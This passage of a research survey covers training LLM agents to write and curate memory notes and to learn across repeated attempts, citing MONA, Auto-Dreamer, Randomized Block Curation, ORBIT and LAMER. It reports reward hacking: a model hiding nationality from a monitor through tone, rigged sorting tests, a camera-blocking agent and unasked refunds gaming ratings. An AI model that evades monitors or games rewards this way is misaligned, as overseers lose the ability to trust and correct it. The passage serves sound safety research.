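Notes from one task can also earn a reward through success on different ones. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Dreamer*, apply this to the job of tidying a memory store. A frozen agent works through tasks, and a frozen writer saves notes after each. Every few sessions, the model in training reads a group of these notes, and the transcripts behind them if it needs to, and writes a new set to replace them. The reward for the new set S is

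r = U(S) + α·(U(S) − E[U(S′)])

where U(S) is the agent's average reward on a set of evaluation tasks when S is its only memory, S′ is S with some entries removed at random, and α sets the weight of the second term.

The second term measures how much average success falls when a random note is removed from S. Suppose S contains the note about the database server and a note about commit messages, and the agent succeeds on both of two tasks. Without the server note it would succeed on only one, but without the commit note it would still succeed on both. Removing one note at random therefore lowers average success from 1 to 0.75, a difference of 0.25. If S instead contained two copies of the server note, removing either copy would change nothing, and the difference would be 0. In training, this term kept the store small while reducing success only slightly.

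Ye and colleagues trained a 14-billion-weight model on ScienceWorld alone and then used it on other benchmarks as well:

| Benchmark | No memory (%) | Untrained tidying model (%) | Trained tidying model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 28.7 | 31.4 | 41.1 |
| ALFWorld | 30.8 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| WebArena | 44.6 | 46.6 | 52.3 |

On ALFWorld, almost all the improvement came from the system's design rather than from training. One reason is that training taught the model to prefer general advice. In one task, the agent had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The trained model's notes explained step by step how to examine objects but omitted the objects' locations, and the agent kept searching the wrong desk. When the researchers excluded tasks of this kind, the benefit of training rose from 1.0 to 4.9 points.

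The same experiments tested the model from *Mem-α*, which had learned to write notes for answering questions. With its notes, the agent succeeded on 57.4 percent of ALFWorld tasks, nearly as many as with the trained tidying model. On ScienceWorld it succeeded on only 30.0 percent, barely more than without memory, so notes that are good for answering questions don't always help an agent act.

Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, also aim at success on new tasks, but they use new tasks only in the final evaluation. They train a model to read the transcripts of three or five tasks, along with the instructions the agent followed, and to write better instructions. The reward is the agent's average success when it attempts the same tasks again under the new instructions. The model could therefore earn a high reward by writing down the answers to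 those tasks, so the researchers tell it to write instructions for future tasks.

Some of what the model learned carried over to a kind of task it had not seen in training. On ALFWorld tasks that involve cooling an object, the agent's success rate was 13.3 percent with the original instructions. It rose to 42.4 percent with instructions from an untrained model and 49.2 percent with those from the trained one, when each model read three tasks at a time. The improvement over 13.3 percent is somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of ten versions of the instructions using scores on the same tasks they report. The comparison between the trained and untrained models is fairer, because both had this advantage.

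Training on MiniHack, a set of small grid-world games, had mixed effects on performance in ALFWorld, a very different benchmark. A model trained on five MiniHack tasks at a time did better than the untrained model on four of the six kinds of ALFWorld task, but one trained on three at a time did worse on all six.

### How far the incentive reaches

These projects reward different uses of a note:

| Work | Later use that the reward counts | Who reads the notes |
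|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Questions about a text of up to 30,000 tokens | A frozen model |
| Zhang and colleagues | None | Nobody |
| Luo and colleagues | The rest of the same task | The model in training |
| Ye and colleagues | Other tasks in the same environment | A frozen agent |
| Shalev and colleagues | The same tasks again | A frozen agent |

In every row except the second, the later use takes place inside the training episode, so the write can affect the reward through the reader's context. The writer can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on a later context. The developers create this incentive on purpose, because the training is meant to make notes useful to whoever reads them. With a reference store, as with a user who checks the notes file the same evening, the incentive applies only to the contents of the store.

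The incentive covers only the later results that count toward the reward. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they limit memory to one episode and one user. In the other projects, the later sessions are simulated or replaced by a set of questions. None of them rewards a model for what happens to a real customer next month, let alone for all the later effects of a note. As in the searches for memory designs, the later questions or tasks in *Mem-α* and *Auto-Dreamer* don't depend on the notes, so a model would get no reward for steering people toward easier requests.

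What the model learns may still apply more widely. The *Mem-α* model was trained on texts of at most 30,000 tokens and did well on some longer than 400,000. This shows that its way of taking notes works for longer texts, but not that the model values distant events.

Most of these projects also can't show whether a model would give up present success to help a later session, because a model that only manages notes has no other work to neglect. Luo and colleagues' agents have to repair software, and saving a file uses one of the 40 actions they are allowed for each repair. Training taught them to spend effort now for the benefit of a later context, though only within the same task.

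### Approval in place of later results

An overseer's approval can take the place of later results, as in MONA (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). At each step, training favors the action a that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where s is the present situation, r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary training, by contrast, produced the rigged test cases described earlier. In one example, the model had to write a program that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, always with a list already in order, and then a program that returned the list unchanged.

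Another of the MONA experiments comes closer to a memory store. Farquhar and colleagues had a model summarize a loan application and then accept or reject it after reading only its own summary. They built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most

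0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4, and its summaries almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the same finances more critically for the English applicant, whom the data marked for rejection. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's score dropped sharply. With MONA, the score stayed at about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

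The monitor probably did not cause the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suggest the model already tended not to mention it before this training.

Farquhar and colleagues would allow an overseer to consult forecasts, prediction markets or the model's own explanation of its action, but not the action's results. They tested a version that broke this rule by passing each summary to a frozen model and basing approval on that model's decision. The model in training soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to the rewarded answer.

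*Mem-α*, *Auto-Dreamer* and the trained writer of instructions all score notes in much the same way, by giving them to a frozen model and measuring how well it does. None of those papers makes the comparison, but the similarity suggests that their training could also produce notes that influence the model reading them in ways a person would not notice. The danger is smaller when the developers want the answer being rewarded, as with factual questions. With the loan data, the researchers deliberately rewarded an answer they did not want.

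Training the writer and the reader together may add to the problem. Early in ordinary training on the loans, a frozen model could use the summaries well. Later, the trained model read its own summaries much better than the frozen model did, which Farquhar and colleagues take as a sign that the two steps had become coordinated. An agent that learns to both write and read files could develop similar conventions.

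### What approval costs

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA can find an optimal policy by looking one step ahead if approval is perfect, meaning that r_A equals the future reward an optimal policy would earn after the action. If r_A is instead based on the future reward a human expert would earn, the resulting policy is at least as good as the expert's. But a real overseer will miss good moves. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move the Go program AlphaGo made in 2016, which top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved it, so a model trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it.

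In a small simulated game, an agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches. It can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Using data released with the original experiments, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that after ordinary training the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of cases. With MONA and ideal approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

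Heath then replaced the ideal approval with the estimates of a trained overseer. The agent still never cheated, but in the best run it did the task properly only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath attributes the failures to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it is weak evidence of how much imperfect approval hurts performance. The absence of cheating isn't strong evidence of safety either, because an agent that rarely finishes the task has had little chance to cheat.

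### Approving a note before anyone reads it

Farquhar and colleagues do not apply their method to memory stores, so this is an inference from their work. With each session as one step, an overseer would estimate how useful the coding assistant's note will be, and that estimate would add to Monday's reward, as the user's request did in the earlier example. The note about the database server would probably get enough approval to offset the 0.1 reduction in reward for writing it. A note that only works through a private convention would get no extra reward, because the overseer would see no use in it.

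The memory projects contain partial tests of this idea. In DeltaMem, the reference store has much the same role as the overseer, because it reflects a judgment, made before any later session, about what is worth keeping. Training on that judgment improved later answers by about four points on LoCoMo. In *Mem-α*, the language model also checks each memory command before the questions are asked. Removing this part of the reward lowered the average score from 0.642 to 0.543. Judgments made at the time of writing can therefore teach a model something useful about notes.

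An overseer is likely to undervalue notes whose use is hard to foresee. The agent needed the note "The alarm clock is on desk 2," which looks trivial next to a general procedure for examining objects. An overseer who prefers notes that sound wise would train the model to write less useful ones.

Approval also has to replace the reward from later use, or the incentive remains. *Mem-α* combines the two, so its model is still rewarded for how its notes affect the reader's answers. The loan experiment shows the risk of combining them. In ordinary training, a monitor judged each of the model's summaries, and the model also received a reward for the final decision. It learned to write summaries that satisfied the monitor and earned the reward.

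## Choosing which notes to keep by their measured effect

A developer can make the memory store more useful to later sessions without training or rewarding the model that writes the notes. The model writes notes without restriction, and the developer keeps only those that raise success on later tasks.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, tested this with ACE, which adds lessons to a playbook, and Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its whole text. In their version of ACE, lessons never leave the playbook, although code merges near-duplicates. They used three open models on AppWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop (a simulated online shop), in 19 settings that each combined a memory system, model, benchmark and kind of feedback. In every setting, the agent wrote three playbooks from the same training tasks, taken in a different order each time.

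### Unstable playbooks

On AppWorld, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 78.4 out of 100 without a playbook. When ACE's Reflector was told only whether each task had passed, the three playbooks lowered the score to 31.2, 17.7 and 8.7. When it was given the result of every unit test, the scores with the three playbooks were 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0. One of these playbooks helped and two did serious harm, although they differed only in the order of the tasks and the randomness in the model's outputs.

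These swings are too large to be noise, since rescoring a playbook changed its result by at most 5 points. On ALFWorld's household tasks, though, the same model's first playbook raised success from 74.9 to 97.5. Across the 11 ACE settings, the first playbook helped in five, hurt in four and made little difference in two.

In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) found a similar contrast with other models. Dynamic Cheatsheet raised the success rate on household tasks from 64.6 to 70.7 percent but cut the average WebShop score from 0.429 to 0.136.

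### A harmful rule with 123 helpful tags

ACE's Reflector tags the lessons that bore on each attempt as helpful or harmful, but it can miss a bad lesson. In the setting with the 69.6-point loss, one lesson was to always give a concrete answer when declaring a task complete. The Reflector tagged it helpful 123 times and never harmful, even though many AppWorld tasks expect no answer and giving one makes the attempt fail. With this lesson and others like it in the context, the agent gave an answer on 69.0 percent of such tasks, compared with 37.5 percent without them.

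The rule applies at the end of every task, so it could be tagged many times. The Reflector's input showed that the agent had followed a sensible-sounding rule, but not how the attempt would have gone without it. When the input showed which unit tests failed, the Reflector wrote no such rule.

The agent sometimes judged its rules better than this. The smallest model, with 9 billion weights, tagged most of its harmful rules as harmful. But across 81 groups of lessons, the rank correlation between helpful tags and measured effect was only 0.21.

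### Randomized Block Curation

Pham and colleagues replace the tags with an experiment called Randomized Block Curation. A single lesson rarely changes the success rate enough to measure, so code first groups the lessons into eight blocks by meaning. The agent then makes 600 to 684 attempts at a set of practice tasks. Before each attempt, code flips a fair coin for every block to decide whether to include it in the context.

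Let y be the success of an attempt, and let z(j) be 1 if the context included block j and 0 if it did not. The block's effect is

θ(j) = E[y | z(j) = 1] − E[y | z(j) = 0]

The measured effect of block j is the average success with the block minus the average success without it. Because the coin flips are independent, the other blocks are equally common in both groups. The difference is therefore the average gain from adding block j, taken over every combination of the other blocks. The same attempts can be used to measure all eight blocks.

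In practice, a regression estimates the effects by choosing the values of α and θ that minimize

Σ(i) [y(i) − α(x(i)) − Σ(j) θ(j)·z(i, j)]² + λ·Σ(j) θ(j)²

where i numbers the attempts, x(i) is the task, and α allows for some tasks being harder than others. The last term shrinks all the estimates by about the same factor, which mostly preserves their signs and order.

The variance of each estimate is about 4σ²/n, where n is the number of attempts and σ² is the variance of success on a task. If σ is 0.5, the highest value for a success-or-failure score, 684 attempts give a standard error of about 3.8 points. An effect of 2 points would be too small to distinguish from noise. The block containing the rule about answers had an estimated effect of −31.8 points, far larger than the noise.

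Code keeps the blocks with positive estimates, starting with the highest estimate, until the selection reaches 40 percent of the playbook's original length. It does this for each of the three playbooks, so there are seven candidates: three selections, three whole playbooks and no playbook. The agent tries each candidate in new attempts at the practice tasks, and the developer uses the one with the highest average. The researchers then measured final success on tasks that had not been used to make the choice.

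### An example with two blocks

Suppose the coding assistant's playbook has two blocks. Block A explains how to set up the project's tests, including the database server. Block B tells the assistant to rerun every test after each small edit, which uses up its time. Its true success rates are:

| Blocks in the context | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50 |
| A only | 70 |
| B only | 40 |
| A and B | 50 |

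Each combination comes up in about a quarter of the practice attempts. Success averages (70 + 50)/2 = 60 percent with block A and (50 + 40)/2 = 45 percent without it, so A's effect is +15 points. Success averages 45 percent with block B and 60 percent without it, so B's effect is −15 points. The method keeps A, drops B and reaches 70 percent. A developer who compared only the whole playbook with no playbook would have seen 50 percent both times and concluded that the notes were worthless.

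Keeping every block with a positive average effect can also give a worse result than keeping fewer. Suppose the four rates were 50 percent with neither block, 80 with A alone, 70 with B alone and 65 with both. The average effects would be +12.5 points for A and +2.5 for B, but keeping both would do worse than keeping only A. The limit on length sometimes prevents this mistake by leaving no room for blocks with small effects. In one ALFWorld setting, using every block with a positive estimate scored 75.9, while stopping at 40 percent of the length scored 83.1.

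### How much the selection gained

These are the averages over all 19 settings:

| What the agent read | Average success |
|---|---|
| No playbook | 54.1 |
| A whole playbook | 55.5 |
| The lessons the memory system itself rated best | 53.8 |
| Random lessons | 53.9 |
| The best blocks of one playbook | 61.6 |
| The best of three whole playbooks, or none | 66.4 |
| Randomized Block Curation with three playbooks | 66.9 |

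Most of the large gain from 55.5 to 66.9 doesn't require sorting lessons into blocks, because writing three playbooks and picking the best whole one, or none, already gives 66.4. Pham and colleagues took that simpler rule from Nguyen and colleagues, who keep a rewritten memory only if it does better on tasks set aside for testing.

Selecting blocks rather than whole playbooks makes more difference when every playbook is bad. On WebShop, the smallest model scored 43.8 without a playbook and lower with each of the three playbooks, but it scored 49.6 with a selection of blocks from one of them. Selecting blocks also helps when playbooks grow long. After up to ten passes through the training tasks, it beat choosing among whole playbooks by 3.1 points on average.

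Writing and testing three playbooks takes more than three times as many attempts as writing one and selecting its best blocks. The method also needs practice tasks that resemble the later ones. On AppWorld, the practice tasks came from a different part of the benchmark, and in one Dynamic Cheatsheet setting, using the chosen playbook scored 7.1 points lower than using none.

Choosing notes by their results on the tasks that produced them overestimates how well the notes will work on new tasks. When Nguyen and colleagues chose notes this way, their agent succeeded on 100 percent of the original tasks but 66.7 percent of new ones. When they used separate tasks to choose the notes, the agent succeeded on 67.3 percent of new ones. In this test, using separate tasks corrected the estimate far more than it improved the agent.

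Selection matters less when a store contains few bad notes. In *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Reddy (2026) found that agents with memory solved 47 to 49 of 50 new household tasks, against 39 without it. The rule for discarding old entries made no measurable difference until Reddy filled three-quarters of the store with artificial distractions.

### How far back the credit goes

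Other systems keep a running score for each note while the agent works. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, every stored experience has a value Q, and each time the agent uses the experience, code updates the value by

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where r is the reward for the present task and α is a step size. With α = 0.1, a success raises a value of 0.5 to 0.55. Code then favors experiences that are both similar to the request and high in value.

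Unless the system includes notes at random, a high value is weaker evidence that a note helps. If the system retrieves a note mostly for easy requests, the note's value will rise even if the agent would have succeeded without it.

MemRL gives credit only to the experiences the agent read for the current task. Suppose the coding assistant reads Monday's note on Tuesday, writes a better one, and succeeds on Wednesday after reading only Tuesday's note. Under MemRL, that success raises the value of Tuesday's note but not Monday's. *MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a record of which notes the agent had read when it produced each new one. It passes credit back along this record with weight (γλ)^d, where d is the number of steps back and γ and λ are settings between 0 and 1. If γλ is 0.5, Monday's note gets half the adjustment that Tuesday's note gets.

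When Liao and colleagues set λ to 0, which stops credit from reaching these earlier notes, success on new tasks fell by 8.6, 4.4 and 4.9 points on three benchmarks. The first figure is uncertain because results on that benchmark varied by about 3 points between runs. Passing back too much credit also hurt performance. The language model was frozen throughout, so a developer can change the time horizon of such a system by adjusting λ, without retraining the model.

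### Useful notes without a far-sighted writer

*Selection vs Control*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that people use "optimizer" for two things, selection and control. Randomized Block Curation is a clear case of selection, since it tries many versions of a playbook and keeps the one that does best. A session that wrote a note to change what happens later would be closer to control, because it would have to act without first trying the alternatives.

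In an influence diagram of the curation, the decision is which blocks to load, and the utility is success on later tasks. A path runs from the decision through the later context to the utility, so the selection procedure can have an instrumental control incentive on that context. The model that wrote the lessons gets no such incentive from the procedure, because the results don't affect its weights or any reward it gets for writing them.

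The surviving notes can still look as if their writer planned ahead. Suppose the coding assistant gives no weight to later sessions and writes notes out of habit, some useful and some not. After selection, the file might hold only the note about the database server and a few others that save time. Someone who read only this file would overestimate the assistant's foresight, just as someone who reads only an anthology will overestimate how well its authors usually write.

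The ACE results show how much selection can contribute. ACE instructs the model to write lessons that will help later, but agents averaged 51.2 with whole playbooks, below the 54.4 they scored without one. After curation, the average was 67.2. Writing contributed more with Dynamic Cheatsheet, whose whole playbooks averaged 61.3, compared with 53.8 without one. Selection can only keep useful notes that the model has already written.

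To learn whether a model writes for later sessions, a developer would have to examine all its notes, including the discarded ones. Selection might also indirectly affect what the model writes. If the model reads the surviving notes before writing new ones, it may imitate them, since models tend to repeat what is in their context. Pham and colleagues did not test this, because their playbooks stayed fixed once written.

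### Notes that raise the score in the wrong way

A measured effect shows that a block raises the score, but not how. If a block contained an instruction for the coding assistant to delete failing tests, and the score depended only on how many tests failed, the block would have a positive effect and the method would keep it. Pham and colleagues did not look for such notes or test the method with real users, whose requests might change in response to the notes.

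Other experiments suggest that the risk is real. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, giving them invented records of past actions and the feedback each action had received. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models of the time chose an action that had scored well before but went against the interests of the user or the business. In one example, a customer service agent offers refunds nobody has asked for because earlier refunds received good ratings. The researchers designed the cases to bring out this behavior, so the figure doesn't show how common it is in ordinary use. But a system that keeps notes based on measured success would keep one recommending refunds if it measured success by ratings.

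People may be able to catch some of these notes by reading them. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite a frozen model's instructions and kept versions that earned more reward. The reward had deliberate flaws. In one task, the model had to build a chain of words and list possible faults in it, but the grader also read the list, so admitting a fault could lower the score. Instructions that led the model to exploit such flaws usually described the trick in plain words. When another model removed those lines, the frozen model exploited the flaws less and did better on the intended task.

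This result probably overstates how easily a reader would notice an undesirable note. In most runs, the optimizing model was explicitly told to look for tricks, and the model that cleaned up the instructions was told which trick to remove. In rare cases, the instructions led to the same behavior without describing it. A reader would also have missed the rule about always supplying an answer, because it sounds like good advice. A developer who wants to keep only good notes therefore has to both read them and measure their effects.

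## Training models for total reward over several attempts

Selecting notes by their effect does not train the model that wrote them to make its early attempts informative. A developer can train for this by keeping a record of each attempt in the context and training the model on the total reward from several attempts. Training then credits the model's actions in the first attempt with the rewards from later attempts as well as the reward from the first.

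Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the outer loop trains the model to learn better in the inner loop. Training counts the rewards from all the attempts together, so the whole series is a single training episode, though papers on the subject usually call each attempt an episode.

### The sum over attempts

Let R(n) be the reward for attempt n, N the number of attempts, and γ the weight on each next attempt. Training maximizes the average of

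R(1) + γR(2) + γ²R(3) + … + γ^(N−1)·R(N)

An action in attempt n gets credit for R(n) + γR(n+1) + … up to the last attempt. If γ is 0, each attempt gets credit only for its own reward, even if the model can still read earlier attempts. *ReAPO* (2026), for example, keeps failed attempts at reasoning problems in the context but credits each attempt only with its own result, because the goal is to get correct answers as early as possible.

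### A bandit with two arms

The standard example is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. Suppose the coding assistant can fix a certain kind of bug with either of two tools. The old tool works 60 percent of the time. The new tool either always works on this project or never does, with equal probability. Each success earns a reward of 1.

With only one attempt, the assistant should use the old tool, for an expected reward of 0.6 instead of 0.5. With two attempts, it can try the new tool first and use the result to choose a tool for the second attempt. If the new tool worked, using it again earns 1, and if not, going back to the old tool earns 0.6 on average. The expected reward from the second attempt is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

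| Plan | First attempt | Second attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tool twice | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Old tool, then new tool | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| New tool, then whichever is better | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Trying the new tool lowers reward by 0.1 now and raises it by 0.2 on the next attempt, so it raises the discounted total if γ is above 0.5. With three attempts, the assistant can use what it learned twice, and a γ above about 0.37 is enough. On the last attempt, trying an unknown tool is never worthwhile in this example, because no later attempt can use the result. The assistant also gains from the experiment only if it can see a record of how its first attempt went.

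The best strategy also depends on when the series ends. Some training programs stop as soon as an attempt succeeds. Using the old tool twice would then earn 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, while starting with the new tool would earn 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80. Finding a tool that always works has no further value once the series is over, so early experiments increase total reward only when their failures are informative enough.

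### RL² and Algorithm Distillation

In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks to maximize total discounted reward over a series of attempts at the same task. The network's internal state carried over between attempts but not between tasks. The tasks were bandits with up to 50 arms, random decision problems with ten states and five actions, and mazes that the agent saw through a simulated camera.

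With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the network collected an average reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems, and 49.9 for random choices. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, less than the Gittins index's 463.7. In the small mazes, the network took an average of 52.4 steps to find the target on its first attempt and 39.1 on its second, when it could remember where the target was.

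In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), Laskin, Wang and colleagues got a model to improve over several attempts without training it on reward. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on many tasks and saved the full history of each run, from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones. Then they trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. Since the algorithms improved during each run, an accurate prediction had to be a slightly better action than the ones before it. The tasks were ten-armed bandits, dark rooms in which an agent had to find an invisible goal or an invisible key and door, and a water maze with a hidden platform.

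With its weights fixed, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next on new tasks, provided its context covered about two to four attempts. A transformer trained only on expert play mostly failed to improve. The transformer that improved explored because the algorithms it imitated had explored. Its own training never reinforced an action for leading to a later reward, so a model can explore for the benefit of later attempts without any incentive to do so in training.

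Researchers have continued to work on small agents of this kind. *METTA* (2026), which uses a more adaptable memory than a recurrent network's, did much better than RL² on task families it was not trained on.

### Keeping full transcripts

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models with as few additions as possible. Its method, ORBIT, gives a model three attempts at a game and keeps the complete transcript of each in the context. The instructions tell the model that it will play the same game several times and should use what it learns. The reward is the number of successful attempts.

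ORBIT uses GRPO, which favors the actions in above-average runs, so it can reward a failure that taught the model something. Suppose each run is three attempts at a game, and runs average one success. A run that fails once and then succeeds twice is one above average, so training makes everything in it more likely, including the failed attempt. A run that succeeds by luck and then fails twice is exactly average, so it gets no boost.

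The training games were rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. Lin and colleagues then tested the models on two games that they had left out of training. In Maze, the agent sees only the squares around it and has nine moves to reach a goal. In Mastermind, it has three guesses to find a hidden sequence. These are the success rates of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on its third attempt:

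| Training | Maze (%) | Mastermind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None on these games | 22 | 27 |
| Same five games, single attempts | 45 | 21 |
| Same five games, three attempts (ORBIT) | 55 | 59 |

With ORBIT, success rose from each attempt to the next in both test games, while after single-attempt training it soon leveled off or fell. ORBIT's advantage is much clearer in Mastermind, where three guesses are rarely enough and an agent needs the clues from its earlier attempts. In Maze, single-attempt training accounts for 23 of the 33 points gained.

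Single-attempt training also explains most of the increase in exploration. After failing once, the untrained model visited an average of 1.64 new states on its next attempt, compared with 4.11 for the model trained on single attempts and 4.69 for the ORBIT model. ORBIT's larger lead in success may come more from making better use of what it found than from the extra exploration.

Lin and colleagues also trained versions with 4 and 14 billion weights. The largest matched GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that has since been replaced, on the two test games. Larger size helped mainly on the third attempt. It helped little on the first, where the 14-billion-weight model sometimes did worse than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models spend the first attempt gathering information. But they compared the saved version of each model that did best on the third attempt, and this selection could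 also favor versions with a weak first attempt.

### Keeping reflections

Full transcripts soon fill the context. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, had the model write a reflection after each failed attempt and trained the reflection on the reward of the next attempt. Their method, LAMER, allows up to three attempts, stops at the first success, and sets γ to 0.6. By default, the context holds both transcripts and reflections. Versions that kept only reflections did slightly better than those that kept both. On the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the model reached 56.4 percent with only reflections and 34.8 percent with only transcripts.

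LAMER shows the clearest sign of sacrificing performance on the first attempt. The table compares it with GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that Jiang and colleagues used for single-attempt training. They trained Qwen3-4B with both methods.

| Task | GiGPO, 1 attempt (%) | GiGPO, within 3 (%) | LAMER, 1 attempt (%) | LAMER, within 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
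| WebShop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

On Minesweeper and WebShop, the LAMER model starts out worse and ends up far ahead. Deliberate exploration seems to explain the worse start better than a lack of practice at first attempts, although Jiang and colleagues did not run an experiment to separate the two. Both methods used 24 attempts per task for each update, but only 8 of LAMER's were first attempts, so less practice could explain the worse start. However, less practice should also have hurt the LAMER model on Sokoban, and it did not start out worse there. The whole Sokoban board is visible, so a first attempt has little hidden information to uncover.

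Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MAGE*, put more emphasis on the end of the series. Their model also makes three attempts in training, and it acts on the reflections it wrote after earlier ones. The reward for an attempt is its improvement on the one before. Without discounting, these rewards add up to

R(1) + [R(2) − R(1)] + [R(3) − R(2)] = R(3)

so only the last attempt counts. This makes exploration attractive even when it is expensive. If the new tool in the bandit example had only a 10 percent chance of working, trying it would lower the total over two attempts from 1.2 to 0.74. But it would raise the expected reward of the last attempt from 0.6 to 0.64. A related method for search agents, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026), can get a similar effect by giving chosen exploration attempts no reward of their own.

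MAGE's training was less extreme than this, because it used a γ of 0.6. With ordinary discounting, an action in the first attempt then gets credit for

0.4·R(1) + 0.24·R(2) + 0.36·R(3)

so 40 percent of the weight is still on the first attempt, compared with about 51 percent in LAMER. (The formula as printed counts the last improvement twice, which would put more weight on the third attempt.)

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on three single-player tasks and two games against opponents. In the games, the model faced a range of fixed opponents and had to work out from its reflections which one it was playing. These are the success rates at the end of testing:

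| Task | GiGPO (%) | LAMER (%) | MAGE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 79.7 | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| Sokoban | 71.9 | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| ALFWorld | 88.3 | 89.8 | 91.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 41.4 | 60.2 | 67.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 65.6 | 59.4 | 65.6 |

Methods that only prompted the untrained model did far worse on most tasks, but about as well as MAGE on Kuhn poker, a simplified game with three cards. Some of MAGE's leads are small. All the scores are consistent with a test of 128 tasks, which would mean MAGE beat LAMER on ALFWorld by two tasks. LAMER's 70.3 percent on WebShop is well below the 89.1 percent that Jiang and colleagues reported, so this comparison may understate LAMER's performance.

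MAGE's success rate rose from 66.4 to 100 percent over five attempts on WebShop, and from 40.6 to 77.3 percent on Sokoban. But these figures count a task as solved if any attempt so far has succeeded, so they can't fall. If every Sokoban puzzle were equally hard, three independent attempts with a 40.6 percent chance each would solve about 79 percent of them. The comparison with GiGPO is therefore better evidence of learning than the rise.

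Yang and colleagues tested transfer only to harder or unfamiliar versions of the training tasks. After training on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, the model solved 46.1 percent of puzzles with three. It reached 96.1 percent on unfamiliar WebShop tasks, compared with 68.8 percent for GiGPO. Its rate of draws rose from 81.2 to 100 percent against a tic-tac-toe program much stronger than those it had trained with. ORBIT offers a stronger kind of evidence for transfer, because its test games, Maze and Mastermind, have different rules from anything in its training.

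### Exploring without credit for later attempts

An agent that explores early may appear to be acting for the sake of later attempts. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested whether an agent explores early only if its actions are credited for reward in later attempts. They trained Llama 3.2 3B to estimate each action's value from a record of earlier attempts, with and without this credit.

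On a three-armed bandit, the model explored about as well when each attempt was credited only with its own reward. In a small grid where the model had to find a goal, the same change lowered its score from 0.670 to 0.408, on a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect play scores 1. The model did not explore in either setting when it had no usable memory or when the task changed after every attempt.

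Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the model's estimates vary from one context to another when it has little evidence. An arm with little evidence will therefore sometimes have the highest estimate, and the model tries it. This resembles Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible payoff for each arm at random and picks the arm with the highest draw. They did not verify this explanation, but their result means that early exploration alone can't establish that a model gives weight to later attempts. A drop in first-attempt success, as with LAMER, is better evidence, and a change in behavior when no attempts remain would be better still.

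### Training the gain into the weights

*Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do better on its first attempt by learning from its second. The model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a reflection if the attempt went badly, and tries again with the reflection in its context. The reflection receives the same reward as the second attempt. A further training step teaches the model to produce successful second attempts from the task description alone, so users get the benefit without a reflection or retry.

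The gains were largest when the model had to discover the rules for itself. On Sokoban without instructions, Qwen3-4B's reward was 0.06 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.87 with training for total reward over several attempts. Olmo-3-7B's reward rose from 0.04 to 0.20. On questions that required searching for information, the gains were at most 11 points. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) similarly lets a model revise its answers using a memory of the previous attempt, then updates the weights.

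Shi and colleagues' method rewards each attempt only for its own result, and each reflection for the result of the next attempt. Reflections that work well also go into a memory that the model reads when it reflects on other tasks, but the reward doesn't count this later use. The model therefore has an incentive to write reflections that help the next attempt but none to make them useful for other tasks, although they can affect both.

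### Where the incentive ends

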